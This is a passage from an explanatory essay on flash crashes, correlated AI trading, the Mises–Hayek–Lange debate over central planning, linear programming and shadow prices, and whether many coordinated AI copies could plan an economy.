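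*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the futures regulator, describes how traders who profit from price gaps between markets then spread the fall from futures to shares within minutes. Many firms stopped trading because they no longer trusted their data. They had some reason for distrust, since the New York Stock Exchange was sending out quotes for 1,665 securities at least 5 to 20 seconds late, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). With so few buyers left, some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000.

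The fall in futures ended after an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and prices began to rise when trading resumed. The exchange didn't need to predict the crash or understand its cause for this to work.

Researchers still disagree about what caused the crash, although they have records of every order. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues reported in 2017 that high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three days before. US prosecutors had by then charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders. But Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin found in 2017 that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash. They concluded that the state of the market and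 the large sale were enough to explain it.

Traders can also react to a safeguard before it is triggered. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 percent fall. The markets hit that limit on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the government suspended the rule. Many observers blamed the closures on investors who had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

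### Many firms with similar models

Regulators worry that AI could lead many firms to make the same trades at once. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists this among the main ways AI could threaten the financial system. But it has little data on the problem. The FSB surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) and received 28 responses, and only a few of those authorities were collecting information about correlated trading. In August 2026 the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 governments about the risks of frontier AI and, separately, about a possible disorderly fall in markets (Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*).

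Firms can share a weakness even if they use AI for different purposes, according to a November 2026 European Central Bank paper described in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For instance, a bank might judge borrowers with the same underlying model that a fund uses to pick shares. If that model is too optimistic about one industry, both could lose money when the industry declines. The paper calls for better data on AI use, stronger oversight of the main providers and changes to market safeguards.

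It isn't clear how strongly AI traders would follow one another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models copied other traders less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. In a different test, models copied analysts' ratings when the ratings were in their instructions. No study has shown which behaviour dominates in live markets.

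Variety alone wouldn't solve the problem. In the experiments by Saxena and colleagues, six copies of Gemini-3-Flash kept the price at exactly 60, six copies of Qwen3-14B always produced a bubble, and six different models produced a bubble about half the time. Identical traders made the market easier to predict, but it was stable only if their shared forecasting method was sound. A regulator who wanted a stable market would therefore have to test combinations of models, and retest them whenever a firm switched models.

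A single agent that made every investment decision would no longer have to guess what rival forecasters would do. But it would also have no market prices to learn from, because those come from people trading on what each of them knows.

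## Economic planning: one planner or many decision makers

If a government owned every factory, mine and machine, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no market prices. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that such a government could not run its economy rationally. It might know that it preferred a thousand hectolitres of wine to five hundred of oil. But it would also have to choose how to produce things, for example whether to generate electricity by damming a river or extending a coal mine. The two projects would use different amounts of steel, cement, labour and time, and without prices the planners couldn't add these up to see which cost less.

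In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find prices by trial and error. They would announce a price for steel, raise it if factories ordered more than was available, and lower it if steel went unsold. Lange assumed that prices would settle, but in 1960 Herbert Scarf described a three-good economy in which prices adjusted this way cycle forever.

By 1967 Lange thought computers had made the reply much simpler: "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could solve the equations for supply and demand in less than a second, and that the market could be seen as a "computing device of the preelectronic age". He admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer. Even so, he thought planners needed computers for long-term investment, because current prices reflect current conditions, which large investments change.

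A planner can't use the equations without the figures to put into them. Friedrich Hayek, Mises's younger colleague, made this objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes daily. Statistics leave out much of it because they combine items that differ in quality and location.

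Hayek wanted to leave decisions to people with local knowledge, who could use prices to learn what they needed to know about conditions elsewhere. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

The dispute mixes three claims: that nobody could calculate a plan for a whole economy, that nobody could gather the knowledge it requires, and that people would lie to the planner. An agent might overcome one of these obstacles and still fail because of another.

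### Calculating the plan

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich invented a method for calculating plans in 1939, after a plywood trust asked for help in dividing logs among its machines. The method is now called linear programming. Suppose a workshop has 100 kilograms of cotton and 80 hours of labour. A batch of towels takes 2 kilograms and 1 hour, and a batch of nappies takes 1 kilogram and 1 hour. The planners value the towels at 5 per batch and the nappies at 3. If t and d are the numbers of batches, the problem is to

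maximise 5t + 3d, subject to 2t + d ≤ 100 and t + d ≤ 80

The best plan is 20 batches of towels and 60 of nappies, worth 280. With one more kilogram of cotton, the workshop could make 21 and 59 batches, worth 282, so a kilogram of cotton is worth 2. An extra hour of labour is worth 1. Economists call these values shadow prices. If someone proposes aprons worth 4 per batch, made from 1 kilogram and 1 hour, the manager can approve them without recalculating the plan, because the inputs are worth only 3 in other uses.

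Shadow prices answer part of Mises's objection, because they give a value to cotton that nobody has traded. Hayek agreed that even a single mind with all the data would need numbers like these. But the calculation can't produce the 5 and the 3, which represent how much the planners want towels and nappies.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long a calculation for the whole Soviet economy would take in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). For n variables, m constraints and an allowed error of ε, the best guarantee for the number of steps was proportional to

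(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Good software could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But planners must also send the right number of coats to Smolensk and to Moscow, so each product needs a separate variable for each place. With a thousand places, the problem has 12 billion variables. If the number of constraints grows in proportion, the solving time grows as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables, so the larger problem would take about 30 billion times as long, or a thousand years instead of one second.

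The American supercomputer El Capitan is roughly 100,000 times as fast as Shalizi's imaginary machine, which would be about 200 times as fast as a 2012 desktop. If El Capitan's processors could share the work perfectly, the thousand-year calculation would take about four days.

Another weakness of the estimate is that it starts from the speed of real software on typical problems, then applies a growth rate that covers the worst possible problem. Taken literally, with a constant of 1 and an error of one in a million, the formula implies that El Capitan would need about four years to solve a problem with even 12 million variables. Desktops solve problems of that size in minutes because real problems are sparse. A coat requires cloth, buttons and labour but no cement or rails, so nearly every entry in the table of inputs is zero, and the software can skip the zeros.

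Suppose each of the 12 billion variables appears in 20 constraints, giving a matrix with 240 billion non-zero entries. Some newer methods improve a plan by going through these entries repeatedly, and each pass would take about a trillion operations. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second could make a million passes in 17 minutes. Leading supercomputers run at more than ten times that speed on a standard sparse problem.

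| Places | Shalizi's machine | El Capitan, same growth rate | Sparse method, a million passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | under a millisecond | 1 second |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 4 days | 17 minutes |
| 1 million | 32 trillion years | 320 million years | 12 days |

The million passes are a guess, and a difficult problem could need far more. But solvers of this kind have handled problems with several billion non-zero entries on one machine. Shalizi rejected the idea that the economy might split into separate problems, because every industry needs labour. A sparse method doesn't require such a split. The table stays sparse because labour adds a long row for each place, not a link between every pair of products.

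Nonlinearity is harder to handle. It causes little trouble when unit costs rise with output, but it can make the planner's problem intractable when they fall. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk burns about the same fuel full or nearly empty, so the planner must choose between a whole flight and none. Many such all-or-nothing choices make the problem hard in the same way as the bank regulator's search for the worst shock, although software often finds good answers.

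Falling costs are a problem for markets too, because they tend to produce monopolies. Markets don't find the ideal plan either, so a planner could outperform a market without finding it. Of the three claims, the one about calculation has weakened the most since 2012.

### Knowledge that didn't reach Moscow

Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, balanced supply and demand for a few thousand broad categories rather than 12 million products, and left ministries and factories to fill in the rest. Kantorovich thought that tables of whole industries were too crude for planning, and the Hungarian data on supply links support his view.

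Soviet planning was often wasteful, and Slate Star Codex's 2014 review of Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty* puts most of the blame on allocation. Managers had strong reasons to work hard, from bonuses and promotion to the threat of a ruined career, but a good factory could stand idle because the plan had not assigned it one small part. Many factories employed fixers, known as *tolkachi*, who kept the plan going by travelling to trade surplus materials for missing ones. This work relied on the kind of knowledge that Hayek said the plan left out.

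Hayek also warned against being reassured by steady national totals. He thought the totals were steady because people constantly make small adjustments, as when one supplier steps in for another that has failed to deliver. A planner who models only the totals may therefore assume that these adjustments will continue, even though the plan is supposed to replace them.

Chile tried to get fresher information to its central planners. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design Cybersyn. FEE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026) describes a plan for factories to send production data to a central network and for officials to watch the economy from an operations room full of screens. The 1973 coup ended the project, as Mises Wire's *Allende’s Central Planning Machine* recounts. Both publishers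 favour free markets and treat Cybersyn as an example of central planning.

It was a poor test of central planning, though, because the system did not calculate a plan for the whole economy. Its software looked for unusual changes in each factory's figures and alerted the factory first, and a problem went to higher levels only if the factory failed to fix it in time. Officials never used the operations room for routine management.

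The telex network behind Cybersyn proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike. Officials used it to learn which roads were open and which trucks were still running, and to direct those trucks to urgent deliveries. Local knowledge reached the centre quickly enough to act on. But the government had one pressing goal and needed to track only a few kinds of facts.

### Paying managers to tell the truth

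A Soviet manager who admitted that a factory could produce more would get a higher target the next year, so managers had reason to understate capacity and overstate needs. Mathematics offers at least a partial way of dealing with such lies, although Shalizi writes that it has no good one. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a bonus scheme that Soviet planners introduced in the early 1970s, in which managers helped set their own targets. Suppose a factory can make 100 units, and its manager earns 2 roubles for each unit of the target, plus 1 for each unit produced above it, minus 3 for each unit short of it.

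| Target the manager names | Bonus for making 100 units |
|---|---|
| 80 | 160 + 20 = 180 |
| 100 | 200 |
| 120 | 240 − 60 = 180 |

Managers earn the most by answering honestly, but only if planners don't use the answers against them later. If naming a target of 100 this year leads to tougher terms next year, a manager may prefer to name 80 and give up 20 roubles now. Planners who want honest answers therefore have to promise not to act on much of what managers tell them.

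The scheme also rewards only what planners can count. A factory judged by quantity is better off making ten million defective products than slightly fewer good ones.

### Walmart and the Martian

Large companies plan internally on a huge scale. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a Martian viewing Earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The Martian would see mostly green, even in capitalist countries, because most people work inside organisations that give them instructions.

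*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes two American companies that took decisions away from local managers. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system for instructing each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. Walmart's computers gathered much of what a shopkeeper knows about what sells, which was once a good example of Hayek's local knowledge.

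But Mrs. Fields didn't have to work out what flour should cost, and Walmart can see what competitors charge. Mises had already made this point about state-owned firms in market economies, which can calculate because they can use market prices. A company also has profit as a simple measure of success, and if it plans badly for long enough, its customers and investors leave. A planner for the whole economy would have no competitor to copy, or to replace it if it planned badly.

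### What AI changes

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case because it can turn what local managers know into data that headquarters can use, and because it lets headquarters process far more data.

Their model is about who should own things. Imagine a café chain in which each manager decides how much effort to put into learning the neighbourhood's tastes. A manager who owns the café can earn something from that effort even if negotiations with headquarters break down, and so has more reason to make it. If headquarters owns the cafés, it can coordinate them. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could earn without headquarters. If headquarters can process information about only K of its N cafés, central ownership is sure to be better when

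λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of one half, λ must exceed 15 if headquarters can handle only ten cafés, but only 1.5 if it can handle all 100. If managers can't pass on what they know, Hayek's conclusion holds and the managers should own the cafés.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α. As early evidence, they cite American retailing, where the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. Most of that rise came before modern AI, and it happened among firms that trade at market prices. The trend supports a forecast of bigger firms much better than one of a planned economy.

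Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could just as easily break up large firms. A café chain's most valuable knowledge, such as how to market itself and manage suppliers, is often at headquarters. If AI makes that knowledge available to everyone, a café may no longer need to belong to a chain. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of one firm can support conclusions about socialism. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can spread outward from headquarters, but expect the gains from coordination to matter more.

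Other critics say that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people trade. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, says Hayek thought that markets produce new signals as well as processing old ones. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* argues that "even superintelligence needs a price". A reader replied that such arguments rule out a totally planned economy but not one far more centralised than today's. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, similarly concludes that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning without refuting Hayek.

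AI companies have joined this debate. In July 2026 Thinking Machines cited Hayek to argue against collecting knowledge for "a centralized intelligence". DBx (2026) reproduces the statement from the *Wall Street Journal*. The company sells tools for customising AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

Nobody has proved that central planning is impossible. Martinelli (2024) suggests in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that the debate over planning has revived because neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that it can't be done in principle.

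### A company of copies

Thousands of AI copies with one objective would have big advantages over Gosplan. If they really shared that objective, they would have no reason to hide capacity or hoard materials from one another. Each copy could also send the others a full record of what it had seen and learned, including skills a human baker could never put into words.

Such a company might not need to gather all its knowledge in one place. In 1960 George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a way to split a large linear programme between a centre and its divisions. The centre announces prices for the resources they share. Each division reports its best plan at those prices, and the centre combines the plans and revises the prices. They reach the best overall plan after a finite number of rounds, although the centre never learns how any division works. The method fails if divisions lie about their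 plans, which copies would be less likely to do than Soviet managers were.

Most of what the copies know would still have to stay with them. Suppose a million of them each wrote 500 words a day about what they had noticed. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, leading models in 2025 could take in up to about a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words, which is 0.15 percent of one day's notes. The company could use many copies to summarise the notes, but summaries leave out details, as Hayek said of statistics, and nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. Some decisions also can't wait for an answer from the centre. A signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to avoid rocks by itself.

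A company whose copies act on information they haven't yet shared isn't strictly a single agent. It is closer to the jointly trained players of the Beer Game, who coordinated through compatible habits. Hayek's argument about where decisions should be made therefore still applies to it. But the argument gives much less reason for the decision makers to have different owners, since a shared objective and internal prices could do some of what a market does.

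The copies would also lack knowledge that nobody has yet. No record shows how many people will buy a new kind of product at a given price, so someone has to make it and offer it for sale. One company can run experiments too, and can share the results faster than rivals would, but it is weaker at choosing what to try. Suppose a good but strange idea has a 10 percent chance of appealing to any one investor. If 20 investors judge it independently, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will back it. If 20 identical copies judge it from the same information, they will probably all agree, and the chance stays near 10 percent.

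The independent investors also waste more money. If each of 20 investors has a 5 percent chance of liking a bad idea, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will back it. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this trade-off in 1986. A company of copies could fund some projects that its model rates poorly, but it would need to know how often to do so.

History suggests that centralised systems have more trouble developing new technology than improving existing technology. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey makes this case in the IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025). Japan was a market economy, but its companies and government coordinated closely. By 1980 its car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, and about two thirds of its research went into improving production processes. Japan fell behind when the most important innovations moved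 to software. It is only one example, though, and it had other troubles, including a financial crash around 1990.

As a company of copies grew, it would also lose prices and profit as guides to its decisions. While it buys steel and sells cars, it can judge what steel is worth from outside prices and how well it is doing from its profit. If it took over the steel mills, the shops and eventually everything else, those prices would disappear. Its profit would also become meaningless because, as Shalizi points out, an economy can't sensibly aim to maximise its claims on itself. Someone would then have to decide how many towels are worth one nappy, and for whom. People disagree about such things, and a faster computer doesn't settle whose preferences should count.

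### Harms that separate owners ignore

Markets are biased too, since they weight people's wants in proportion to their money. They also let decision makers ignore harm that falls on others. Suppose 100 factories share a lake. Each would gain 10 by dumping its waste there, and the waste from each does 15 of damage, spread evenly over all of them. A factory that dumps gains 10 and loses only 0.15 from its own waste, so every factory dumps. Each then loses 15 from the combined waste and ends up 5 worse off than if none had dumped, so a single owner of all 100 would not dump.

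Many of the losses in supply chains, banks and markets fall partly on people other than those who cause them. A firm that keeps no spare stock saves money, but its customers pay part of the cost when it stops delivering. A fund that sells in a hurry lowers the value of what every similar fund owns. No individual firm has enough reason to prevent these losses, even if it foresees them.

A government can often correct a harm like this without running the factories. If it charges 15 for each load of waste, a factory will dump a load only if doing so is worth more than 15 to it. Officials need to know how much damage the waste does, but not how each factory could avoid it. Kantorovich's method can also produce such charges. If the plan limits pollution, the shadow price of that limit is the output the economy gives up for the last bit of clean water.

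Some harms have no such simple price. If one Ecuadorian cargo handler fails, the damage may be small or large, depending on whether another has failed at the same time. To charge each firm for the risk it creates, a government would need a current map of the whole supply network, and firms would have good reason to hide their part of it.
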